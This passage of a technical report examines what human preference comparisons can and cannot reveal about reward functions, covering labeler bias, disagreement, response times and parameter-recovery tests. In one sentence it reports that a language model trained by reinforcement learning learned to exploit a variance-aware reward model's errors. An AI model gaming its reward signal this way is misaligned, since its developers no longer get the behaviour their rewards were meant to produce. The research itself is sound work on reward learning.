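Labelers may not compare clips by total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips. In one, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second. They propose that people respond to regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones.

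Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret identify an equivalent reward, meaning one with the same optimal policies. The proof relies on regret never falling below zero and equaling zero only for clips in which every action is optimal. With infinitely many labels on all possible pairs, those clips rank at the top and so show which actions are optimal in each situation. Any reward that fits the labels must make those same actions optimal. The proof holds with or without noise, as long as labelers pick the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

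Labels driven by summed reward can fail to identify such a reward, and Knox and colleagues give three contexts in which this happens.

Even noiseless labels can leave the best policy undetermined if the labeler compares only outcomes. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, the labeler prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so the labels are the same. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the gamble whenever it is worth taking, even in a clip where the agent loses.

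Noise would fix this in theory, but how much it helps depends on β. With β = 1, labelers would choose the safe clip over the winning one about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize were 11 and 12 times in 100,000 if it were 9. With β = 0.1, they would choose the safe clip 25% of the time if the prize were 11 and 29% if it were 9, a difference we could detect with a few thousand labels.

Noise in the labels does not reveal a constant added to every step's reward, which matters when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. But this change adds 6 to the total for every three-step clip, so comparisons between those clips come out as before. The shift symmetry is harmless when ranking answers to one prompt, but here it reverses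 what the agent should do. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant.

In the third context, each clip is a single step, so the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, doesn't affect the totals and can't be inferred from the labels. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language-model applications treat a whole answer as one step. This shouldn't matter when the exchange ends with the answer, but if the answer affects later turns, the labels don't show how much those turns should count.

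Knox and colleagues also collected labels from online workers on a simple delivery game, and the regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the summed-reward model did. The regret model's main weakness is its assumption that labelers can recognize a good decision, which is less plausible where they lack expertise. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same situation, every action has only one possible outcome and both clips run to the end. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the models may not matter for ordinary chat data. The conditions generally don't hold for excerpts from an AI agent's work on a long task.

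### Hidden types of labeler

The labelers discussed so far have mostly shared the same values. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) let each person weight the features of an answer differently. They show that labels don't reveal how these weights vary across the population if each person makes only one comparison.

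A single example proves this. Suppose half the labelers give length a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1. The first half picks the longer answer 73% of the time and the second half 27%, so the overall share is 50% on every pair. It would also be 50% with weights of 3 and −3, or if nobody cared about length. Adding more labelers, even infinitely many, would not help distinguish these cases.

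Anonymous labels also do not determine the average reward across people who differ, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains. Suppose 73% of people prefer A by 6 and 27% prefer B by 20. About 73% of the labels favor A, as they would if everyone preferred A by 1, although the average reward favors B by about 1. This example assumes that one person's 20 is comparable with another's 6, which the scale symmetry makes doubtful. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way labels also cannot separate lasting differences between people from cases in which people had no preference but the form required a choice.

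Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking people to choose among three answers, such as one long answer and two short ones that are otherwise equal. In the half-and-half population, 58% of those who like length and 16% of those who dislike it pick the long answer. That is 37% overall, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length. A theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012) generalizes this. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, that extreme weights are rare enough, and that people's weights are unrelated to which options they see. Under these conditions, one choice per person among three or more options determines the whole distribution of weights.

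That guarantee assumes infinitely many people, and results on finite data were more modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated person. They then trained a set of language models to fit the hidden types and measured how often the best model for each type ranked answers as that type would:

| Training data | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
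|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Large dataset with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but the models remained far below those trained with known types.

Two-way comparisons can also work if each person makes many varied ones and the dataset records who made them. The number needed grows with the number of features, so Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for rich reward models. Detecting that opposed types exist requires fewer comparisons per person. If the two types give length weights of 1 and −1, a person who judges two separate pairs will choose the longer option both times or the shorter option both times in 61% of cases, compared with 50% if nobody cares about length. This difference is one reason to collect repeated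 labels from each person.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) wrongly credits this result to "Qin et al."; the paper in its reference list is by Chidambaram and colleagues and appeared in the AISTATS proceedings in May 2026. Raheja and Pochhi also write that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, but many varied comparisons per person are an alternative.

The table lists the ambiguities and what would remove each one. The first three symmetries, potential shaping, and the results on regret and hidden types come from published work on learning from comparisons. The split between value and bias follows from elementary algebra on the same kind of formula.

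| Change that leaves the labels the same | What it hides | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all rewards for a prompt | The level of the rewards, and how answers to different prompts compare | Normalization: set the average to zero. Comparing prompts takes labels that connect them |
| Multiply rewards by c and divide β by c | Whether gaps are large or labelers reliable | Normalization: fix the spread of the rewards. Measuring the scale takes a known reward gap |
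| Negate all rewards and all reliabilities | Which labelers are reversed | Assumption: most labelers are reliable. Or data: a pair whose better answer is certain |
| Trade weight between features that always move together | Which feature matters | Data: pairs in which the features vary separately |
| Raise the value of length and lower the bias toward it equally | Whether labelers want length or merely fall for it | Exclusion assumption: padding has no value. Also an assumption that informative length biases people equally |
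| Do the same for screen position | Whether position matters to labelers or only sways them | Exclusion assumption: position has no value. Also data: each pair in both orders |
| Stretch the rewards without changing their order, when labels are noiseless | The size of the gaps | Data: noisy labels. Also an assumption: the noise model is right |
| Move reward between steps and keep the totals | Which step earned the reward | Data: comparisons of fragments |
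| Add a constant to every step when tasks vary in length | Whether the agent should finish or keep going | Data: clips of different lengths. Or an assumption: labelers judge by regret |
| Replace indifferent labelers with two opposed groups | Lasting differences between people | Data: choices among three answers, or many varied comparisons per person |

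## Collecting labels that can separate value, bias and noise

A company can resolve several of the ambiguities in the table above by collecting the right labels, but it has to plan the collection in advance. If the labeling software never stored which answer appeared first, nobody can work that out later.

### Showing pairs in both orders

Suppose labelers choose answer A 80% of the time when it appears first and 50% of the time when it appears second. In log-odds, those shares are 1.39 and 0. As in the earlier examples, half the sum is the value gap, and half the difference is the effect of position. Both come to 0.69 here. With a value gap of 0.69 and no position effect, 67% of labelers would choose A. (Averaging the two percentages gives 65%, which is close. But if the shares were 99% and 50%, the average would be 75%, while the log-odds would give 91%.)

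The software randomly chooses the order of the two answers for each labeler, so nobody has to judge a pair twice and the design needs no extra labels. Randomization matters because if a new model's answers always appear on the left and the old model's on the right, position and model are confounded.

With a hundred labels in each order, the standard error of both estimates is about 0.16, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.69. Measuring a position effect of 0.2 between two equal answers with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 3,200 labels in each order. An auditor can spread these labels over many pairs if position has about the same effect on all of them, but pairs in which one answer is much better add little information. Averaged over both orders, a position effect of 0.2 makes labelers choose the first answer 55% of the time when the answers are equally good, but only 51%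 of the time when they are three points apart.

The calculation assumes that position has no value (the exclusion assumption) and that it affects choices in a particular way. Suppose instead that 30% of labelers click the first answer without reading, and the other 70% compare properly. The same shares of 80% and 50% then imply that the careful labelers choose A 71% of the time, not 67%. Some pairs with an obvious winner are worth including because they can distinguish the two accounts, as they could for length.

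### Asking the same person twice, and letting people decline

Labelers will still disagree after the auditor removes the effect of position. If 60% choose A and 40% choose B, it may be because everyone is slightly unsure, because two camps firmly disagree, or because most people don't care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, works out which labels can distinguish these cases.

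The paper scores a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1, and anything else, such as a tie or a refusal, as 0. For a given question, each labeler has a stable average score m, which is what their answers would average to if someone could ask them over and over. Each labeler also has a stable probability a of having no preference. Three quantities describe the population:

- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average of m across labelers.
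- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across labelers.
- α, which the paper calls non-binary mass, is the average of a.

Most labeling tasks force a choice. The paper assumes that people with no preference then toss a fair coin, so the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2 whatever τ and α are. A 60/40 split means that μ = 0.2, and the other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

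α ≤ 1 − |μ|  and  τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first limit holds because someone who has no preference a fraction a of the time cannot have an average score further from zero than 1 − a. The second holds because τ is the average of m² minus μ², and the average of m² is at most 1 − α. This is because squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits can occur. For the 60/40 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96 − α.

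They also simulated 100,000 forced choices from each of 143 populations that all had μ = 0.4 but differed in τ and α. The share choosing A was essentially the same in every population.

Here are four populations that would all produce a 60/40 split:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Declines if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
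| 60% always want A, 40% always want B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always want A, 80% never have a preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone wants A one time in five and otherwise has no preference | 48% | 48% | 80% |

With a 60/40 split, two different people disagree 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time whatever causes the split, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal the cause. Asking the same person the same question twice does, because their two answers differ 48% of the time if the split is pure noise and never if it is a stable division between people.

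In general, write Y₁ and Y₂ for one person's two answers, scored +1 or −1. If the answers are independent apart from coming from the same person, their product averages m² for that person. Averaging over people and subtracting μ² gives the covariance identity:

τ = average of (Y₁ × Y₂) − μ² = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person)

For the stable division, this is 2 × (0.48 − 0) = 0.96, the largest value possible. For pure noise it is zero.

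However, repeats do not reveal α. The first and last populations in the table give the same results on repeats, although people in one are making noisy choices and people in the other mostly don't care. A button for declining to choose separates these populations, since α is the share of people who press it. But the button alone cannot separate noise from a stable division, because nobody presses it in either case. The paper proves that an auditor needs both kinds of data to determine all three quantities.

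It is optimistic to assume that indifferent labelers choose as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose 10% of labelers want A, 30% want B, and 60% have no preference, but five in six of the indifferent ones choose A when forced to choose. The result is again 60/40 in favor of A, although people who have a preference favor B three to one. In an appendix, Saravanan and colleagues show that if nobody knows how indifferent people choose, forced choices no longer identify even μ. Randomizing the order of the answers makes the coin fair again if indifferent labelers simply click the first answer, but not if they choose the longer one.

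Declining can also mean different things, and separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish ties from refusals. If the company also repeats some of these questions, it can find out whether declining is a stable habit and whether people who decline often also lean toward one answer. Labelers who are paid per item may decline whenever the reading gets tedious, which would inflate α.

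### How many repeats are enough

The paper uses α and τ to decide how the developer should handle each question. If α is above some threshold, the developer should ask for richer feedback. If α is low but τ is high, the developer should personalize by training separately for different groups. If both are low, the disagreement is noise and the developer can average it away.

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee correct decisions. Take 100 questions, a 5% chance of any mistake, and a margin of 0.1, which means that τ and α are always at least 0.1 away from their thresholds. The number of repeat pairs needed per question is then

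(32 / 0.1²) × ln(6 × 100 / 0.05) ≈ 30,000

For each question, the same guarantee also requires about 120,000 forced choices and 1,900 labels with the option to decline. The total for 100 questions is about 18 million labels, which no labeling budget would cover.

Their simulations used far fewer. They covered 360 questions, a third of them noisy, a third divided and a third with many indifferent people, with the same distribution of majorities in all three groups. Each question got 512 forced choices, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of labels with the option to decline. With repeats alone, the simulated auditor could identify the divided questions but confused indifference with noise. With only the option to decline, it could identify indifference but confused division with noise. With both, it could reliably tell the three apart.

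The gap between 30,000 and 64 is partly due to different definitions of success. The guarantee covers the worst case and requires every question to be classified correctly, while the simulations measured the share classified correctly. With 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of τ is about 0.12. The noisy questions in the simulation had a τ of 0.02 and the threshold was 0.15, so random error would make roughly 15% of them look divided. That error rate is acceptable for sorting a large set of questions, but too high for deciding about a single one.

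An auditor who only wants to know how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent needs much less data. Thirty repeat pairs on each of 100 questions give an average τ with a standard error of about 0.02. At this size, the simple estimate of τ needs a correction because the square of a noisy estimate of μ is too large on average. This makes the estimate of τ too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of single labels. For a 60/40 question with 30 labels, the error is 0.03. The paper provides an unbiased estimator.

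All of these experiments used simulated labelers built to match the theory, so they show that the formulas work when the assumptions hold. Real labelers may break the assumptions.

### Memory, position and other ways repeats mislead

The most doubtful assumption is that, for any given person, the two answers are independent. Labelers may remember what they chose and choose it again to be consistent. Suppose the 60/40 split is pure noise, but half of the labelers remember their first answer and repeat it. Labelers overall will then disagree with themselves 24% of the time instead of 48%, and the formula gives τ = 0.48 instead of zero. The auditor would conclude that people have firm, conflicting views when they are actually unsure.

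Labelers are less likely to remember their first answer to a pair if days and many other pairs pass before they see it again. But people can change their minds over a long gap, so a labeler who preferred A in March and sincerely prefers B in June looks noisy. It seems best to use several gaps. If self-agreement is very high after ten minutes, lower after a day, and about the same after a week, then memory (or a mood that lasted through the session) probably explains the extra agreement at ten minutes.

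Repeats can also make a position bias look like a conviction. Suppose that everyone always clicks the first answer, and that the software randomizes the order between people but shows each person the same order both times. The split is 50/50 and nobody disagrees with themselves, so τ comes out at 1, as if the labelers were two opposed camps. If the software swaps the order the second time, everyone disagrees with themselves, which reveals the bias because two randomly chosen people would disagree only 50% of the time. Showing half of the repeats in the same order and half in the opposite order would catch this without requiring more labels.

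Even a correct τ does not measure differences in values, because persistent disagreement can come from people reading the task differently or applying different standards, as Saravanan and colleagues note. A labeler who always favors length out of bias is as persistent as one who sincerely wants it. If all labelers share the same bias, it shifts μ but does not affect τ. Separating values from biases still requires the assumptions in the written statement.

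### Asking whether an answer clears a fixed bar

Comparisons leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, and this becomes a practical problem for reward models that also try to represent disagreement. A variance-aware reward model gives each answer two numbers, the average value r that people place on it and the spread s of those values. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the values follow a normal distribution, so that

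P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Doubling every r and every s doesn't change the comparison probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the size of the spread.

Their remedy is to ask about single answers as well. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and people's ratings of an answer follow a normal distribution, with 84% above 0 and 50% above 1. The average rating is then 1, because half of a normal distribution lies above its average. About 84% lies above the point one standard deviation below the average, so that point is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% of people placed the answer above 0, the average would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be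 2.

One bar would not be enough, because 84% above 0 also fits an average of 2 with a spread of 2. Two bars give two equations for the two unknowns. With z₁ and z₂ for the normal scores of the two percentages (1 and 0 in the example) and t₁ and t₂ for the bars, the solution is

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  r = t₁ + s · z₁

The distance between the bars becomes the unit of measurement, which works only if every labeler puts the bars in the same place. If some labelers are stricter than others about what counts as "good", their differences add to the spread and make the answer look more controversial than it is. The spread also combines noise with persistent disagreement, so repeated labels are still needed to separate the two.

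Getting two percentages for every answer would take many people. With a hundred people per answer, the standard error of the spread in the example is about 0.15. Fang and colleagues avoid needing so many people per answer by training a neural network on all answers at once. They tested it on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared the same answers.

On the RewardBench benchmark, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 3 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, one of the four datasets, had an accuracy of 71.7%. Adding anchor labels raised this to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on where the labels came from. A variance-aware model without anchors reached 73.2%. Its estimates of r and s were strongly correlated, while the anchored models' estimates were less so, as expected if the anchors were helping to separate the two. Half of the anchor data gave most of the benefit.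 Results were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

The anchored models also did better when Fang and colleagues used them to train a small language model or to choose the best of several answers, as judged by a larger reward model. The variance-aware model without anchors chose answers about as well as the ordinary one, but its results deteriorated quickly during reinforcement learning, as the language model learned to exploit the variance-aware model's errors.

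The anchor labels in these tests came not from people but from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's AI models, whose scores Fang and colleagues split at two cutoffs. The anchored models therefore had a capable second source of training information that the comparison models lacked, and some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from solving the identification problem. A single score for each answer also can't show what share of people would put the answer above the bar, which the proof requires. A convincing test would need many people to judge the same answers.

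### Timing the choice

People decide faster when the choice is easy. Psychologists have found this in judgments of brightness, loudness and number, and in choices between colors or amounts of money. If it also holds when people compare AI answers, a faster click suggests a stronger preference.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. The evidence drifts toward the preferred option at speed v, the value gap between the options, and the distance b to each boundary represents caution. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that the model reduces to Bradley-Terry if one ignores the times. The probability of choosing the preferred option is then σ(2bv), which depends only on the product of caution and value gap. A cautious person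 with a gap of 0.5 (b = 1) and a hasty one with a gap of 1 (b = 0.5) both choose their preferred option 73% of the time. But their average decision times are 0.92 and 0.23 in the model's units, so timing can distinguish them.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can also replace assumptions about noise. Suppose someone chooses A on 60 of 100 occasions. Concluding that they prefer A assumes that the noise is symmetric. They might like A better by 1 point on those 60 occasions and B better by 3 points on the other 40, in which case they prefer B by 0.6 points on average.

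In that case their choices of B should be fast, so if they are not, we can rule the case out. The exact condition is that, at every time cutoff, the person has made at least as many choices of A as of B within that time. If 20 choices of A and 10 of B took under two seconds, and A stays ahead at every other cutoff, then the person prefers A (or is at worst indifferent), whatever the shape of the noise. If B is ahead at some cutoff, the condition fails and we can't draw a conclusion from it. The result assumes only that stronger preferences produce faster choices, not how much faster. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the condition always holds when the noise is symmetric, so relying on it loses nothing in the standard models.

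Response times could help even when labels are anonymous and people's preferences differ. In the earlier example, where 73% of people preferred A by 6 and 27% preferred B by 20, the drift-diffusion model implies that those who preferred B would tend to answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together identify the average preference, even if each person answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious.

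The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and ten dollars later. The average of separate estimates for each person was treated as the correct answer. The standard method's estimate of how people weigh money against delay pointed about 6.5 degrees away from that average, and the new method's about 3.6 degrees away, so the standard method was already close. These choices also take much less reading than choosing between two essays.

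The evidence on AI answers is discouraging so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming any exact relation between response time and strength of preference. It ranks each labeler's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to score the answers further apart when the choice was faster. Because it compares labelers only with themselves, a slow reader doesn't look indifferent. With simulated labelers who differed in speed, though, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. Ranking everyone's choices together removed most of the advantage.

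The method performed poorly on MultiPref, which has real response times from 227 crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* suggests this is because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and write a justification, all of which added to the recorded time. Other signals of preference strength did better. When the method ranked pairs by how many of four labelers agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Asking labelers whether their preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement is expensive to measure, though, because it takes several labels per pair.

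There are other reasons to doubt response times for this purpose. Long answers take longer to read, so time is confounded with length, which is a problem if the auditor is worried about length bias. *ResponseRank* compared pairs of similar length to limit this confounding, but response times still didn't help. Some labelers click quickly because they haven't read anything, and a method that treats speed as a sign of strong preference gives those clicks the most weight. Breaks and changes in labelers' caution over a shift can also affect response times.

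Timing also doesn't generally separate a value from a bias. If length strongly attracts a labeler, the choice will be fast whether the labeler values length or is biased toward it. Cognitive modelers do use timing to distinguish some biases, such as a habit of pressing one button. They model the habit as a head start toward that choice before any evidence is weighed, which affects quick choices more than slow ones. Using timing to detect position bias in preference labels would mean adapting this method from cognitive modeling.

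Still, recording response times takes almost no effort. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan say that standard alignment datasets do not yet include them, although MultiPref does. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), they point out that even experiments that aren't about response times have time stamps from which researchers can recover them. For long answers, the time between two submissions is too crude a measure. The software should record when the answers appeared and when the labeler first chose, before any follow-up questions.

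### What the dataset has to store

Each of these designs fails if the dataset lacks the right fields. Besides the prompt, the answers and the choice (including any decision to decline), every label needs five more:

| Field | What to store | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler identity | A code that stays the same across sessions and projects | Match repeats, estimate each labeler's reliability, or compare response times within a person |
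| Order shown | Which answer came first, on every showing | Separate position from value |
| Time | When the answers appeared, when the labeler first chose and when they submitted | Use speed as a signal, or spot labelers who didn't read |
| Session | Which session the label belongs to, and its place in that session | Separate fatigue or mood from lasting views, or check whether memory affects repeats |
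| Feedback received | What reviewers said, about which label, and when the labeler saw it | Tell a learning bias from an ordinary change of mind |

Recording who gave each label raises a privacy concern, since a long record of someone's judgments can reveal their politics or religion. A random code for each labeler is enough for every calculation here, and the company can store the list that links codes to names separately.

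Feedback is probably the easiest field to overlook, because reviewers' comments are often stored in a different system from the labels. To estimate separate learning rates for approval and correction, the auditor needs each person's full sequence of labels and feedback, including the approvals. With only the corrections, the auditor could see that labelers changed but not what they were responding to. The auditor also needs to know when each labeler opened the feedback, since an unread comment cannot have changed their judgment.

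## Testing whether known preferences can be recovered from simulated labelers

Suppose the company has collected its labels with every field in place, and a model fitted to them estimates that labelers value the longer Berlin Wall answer by 0.4 and favor whichever answer comes first by 0.3. The auditor can't check these numbers, because nobody knows what the labelers really value. Parameter recovery avoids this problem by using simulated labelers, whose values the auditor has chosen. It is a standard check in cognitive modeling, but work on reward learning has so far used only parts of it.

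### The procedure in cognitive modeling

Wilson and Collins test parameter recovery by simulating data with known parameter values, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the fitted values with the true ones. In their example, a simulated player chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The player learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate α that sets how much each outcome changes its estimate of a machine's value. It then chooses by the logistic formula with inverse temperature β. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 choices, estimated α and β from them, and repeated this 1,000 times with new values of both parameters.

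The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values, but the fit recovered β best between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of α got worse too. Once a player has learned the values of the two machines, which differ by 0.6, they pick the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000 with β = 10 and about 6 times in a million with β = 20. If players with β = 20 and β = 30 both always pick the better machine, a thousand choices aren't enough to distinguish them. At very low β, the choices are almost random and show little of what the player has learned.

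The result of a recovery test therefore depends on which parameter values the researcher simulates. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range to values fitted to real data, or to earlier studies if there are no data yet, and simulating as widely as possible when the model is completely new. Poor recovery doesn't matter at values that no real person has. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports a recent test of this kind. The researchers used the experiment's own design to simulate 16 datasets of 50 people for each of three learning models in each of three environments, then fitted them with the experiment's own procedure. For the simplest model, the average learning rates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

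The next step is to plot true values against recovered ones. A correlation coefficient alone can mislead, because it stays at 1 even if every estimate is 20% too low. It also depends on how much the simulated labelers differ. Suppose the fit estimates each labeler's position effect with a random error of 0.2. If the simulated effects have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between true and recovered effects is 0.98. If real labelers' effects have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same error gives a correlation of 0.45, and the estimates are of little use for telling which labelers are more biased.

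Wilson and Collins also advise checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other. If they are, but the simulated values were not, the fit is offsetting errors in one parameter with errors in the other. This can happen in the learning model from *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), where a reward from k steps back contributes αβ(1 − α)ᵏ to an option's current value and α is the learning rate. A person with α = 0.2 and β = 5 gives the latest reward a weight of 1, and so does a person with α = 0.25 and β = 4. Their weights for a reward three steps back are 0.51 and 0.42, so only older rewards distinguish them. In a short record the fit will often confuse the two people, and low learning rates will seem to go with high β even if they don't.

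Sometimes rewriting the model or changing the experiment removes the trade-off. If not, Wilson and Collins say researchers should report it, so that nobody mistakes it for a fact about people. (They add that poor recovery may also just mean a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely.)

Leaving out a term can also spoil recovery. In the earlier example by Wilson and Collins, simulated people who lean toward the left-hand option each made ten blocks of 50 choices. The lean itself was not of interest, but including it in the model made the estimates of both the learning rate and β much more accurate.

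### The same test for a reward model

The full procedure comes from cognitive modeling, and it seems that nobody has yet published an application of it to a language-model reward pipeline. Its steps can be applied to preference labels with some changes.

The auditor first needs a known reward, a function that scores every answer in the company's dataset. It could be a formula, such as one point for a correct date and half a point for a useful explanation. A formula is transparent but probably too easy a test, since a network may learn it and still fail to learn people's more complicated preferences. An existing reward model is more realistic, but it may already give long answers higher scores. The auditor then has to treat this tendency as part of the true reward and add any simulated length bias on top.

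The program should then simulate as many labelers as the company employs, each with their own β, position effect and length effect. If the dataset records reviewers' feedback, the simulated labelers can also have separate learning rates for approvals and corrections. Drawing all these parameters independently makes trade-offs between them visible later. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* gives some reason for optimism about the learning rates. It reports a recovery test with separate learning rates for wins and losses, each between 0.01 and 0.99, and the fit recovered both rates and β well unless β was very low. But those simulated players got steady feedback on a simple task, while a labeler judges many different pairs and may hear back about only a few.

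The simulated labelers should judge the company's actual pairs, in the order each was shown, with the same number of labels per person and the same repeats. If the longer answer is also the better explained one in 95% of those pairs, a simulation in which length and explanation quality vary independently would not show whether preferences can be recovered from the company's data.

Finally, the auditor trains the reward model on the simulated labels exactly as the company trains it on real ones. Repeating this a thousand times takes very little compute for a two-parameter model but a great deal for a large network, so a practical compromise may be to do a few full runs and many runs of a smaller network on the same pairs.

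Unlike the payouts in the slot-machine example, preference labels don't fix the scale of the rewards. A fit that halves every gap and doubles every β therefore hasn't failed, because it predicts the same label probabilities. To compare the recovered scores with the true ones, the auditor has to normalize both sets in the same way or include pairs with a known gap.

The network's weights are no use for the comparison either, because two networks with quite different weights can give the same scores. Zhu and colleagues remark that even with simple learning models, researchers are usually more interested in the values a person assigned to the options than in the parameters. For a reward model, the auditor can compare these:

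| What to compare | How | Which error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward differences | Plot true against recovered gaps between answers to the same prompt | Gaps that come back too large or too small |
| Rankings | Count the pairs in the right order, with close pairs separate | Reversed preferences |
| Bias estimates | Set the known position, length and learning effects beside the fitted ones, on average and per labeler | Bias that the fit treats as value or noise |
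| The chosen policy | Pick or train answers with the recovered reward, then score them with the true one | Rare errors that optimization finds |

The check in the last row takes the most resources and is the easiest to skip. Suppose a recovered reward model ranks 16 answers to a prompt correctly, except that it puts the worst one, which is padded with empty sentences, at the top. The model still orders 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, or 87.5%, but a developer who uses it to select the best answer gets the worst one.

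Two neural reward models trained on the same data normally disagree somewhat. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from how people moved in a road-crossing game and a driving game. When they repeated the training with a different random start, the two rewards correlated at about 0.80 in the first game and 0.87 in the second. An auditor could likewise train two reward models from different random starts on the same simulated labels, to learn how much of the mismatch with the known preferences comes from training alone. The two models could agree closely and still be wrong, since they could both have learned the same bias.

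### Leaving position out of the model

We can work out one failure by hand. Let answer A be better than B by 1, with β = 1, and let simulated labelers favor whichever answer comes first by 1. The software shows each order half the time. When A comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are 1 + 1 = 2, so 88% of labels favor A. When A comes second, the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, so 50% do. Overall, A gets 69% of the labels.

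Now fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, which has no term for position. The gap that produces a 69% share is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. The order was perfectly balanced, and the fit still loses a fifth of the gap. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Overall share | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 0.40 |
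| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 3.58 |

Balancing the order of the answers stops position from favoring either one on average, but position still makes the labels less consistent. A model without a position term fits that inconsistency as noise and underestimates the preference gap between the answers. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth and large ones by less.

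Neither a correlation nor a ranking would reveal this error, because the recovered gaps in the table rise almost linearly with the true ones and every pair is in the right order. Only the plot of reward differences shows it. The error does not affect choosing the best of several answers by score. But reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, and smaller rewards count for less against that penalty. The error can also distort comparisons between topics. If an answer's position influences labelers when they judge medical answers but not poems, a true gap of 1 in both is recovered as 0.80 for medicine and 1 for poetry.

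A single simulated dataset might not reveal the error either. With a hundred labels in each order, the recovered gap has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across simulations, so a run that returns 0.95 is not unusual. The average of a hundred such runs has a standard error of 0.014, which is small enough to make the shortfall obvious. Collecting more labels in each run makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the shortfall.

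If the model includes position, it recovers the true value of 1 for both the gap and the position effect. Leaving position out would have caused a larger error if the company had not balanced the order. With A first 80% of the time, the recovered gap would be 1.42, and two equally good answers would appear to be 0.57 apart.

### Too many parameters

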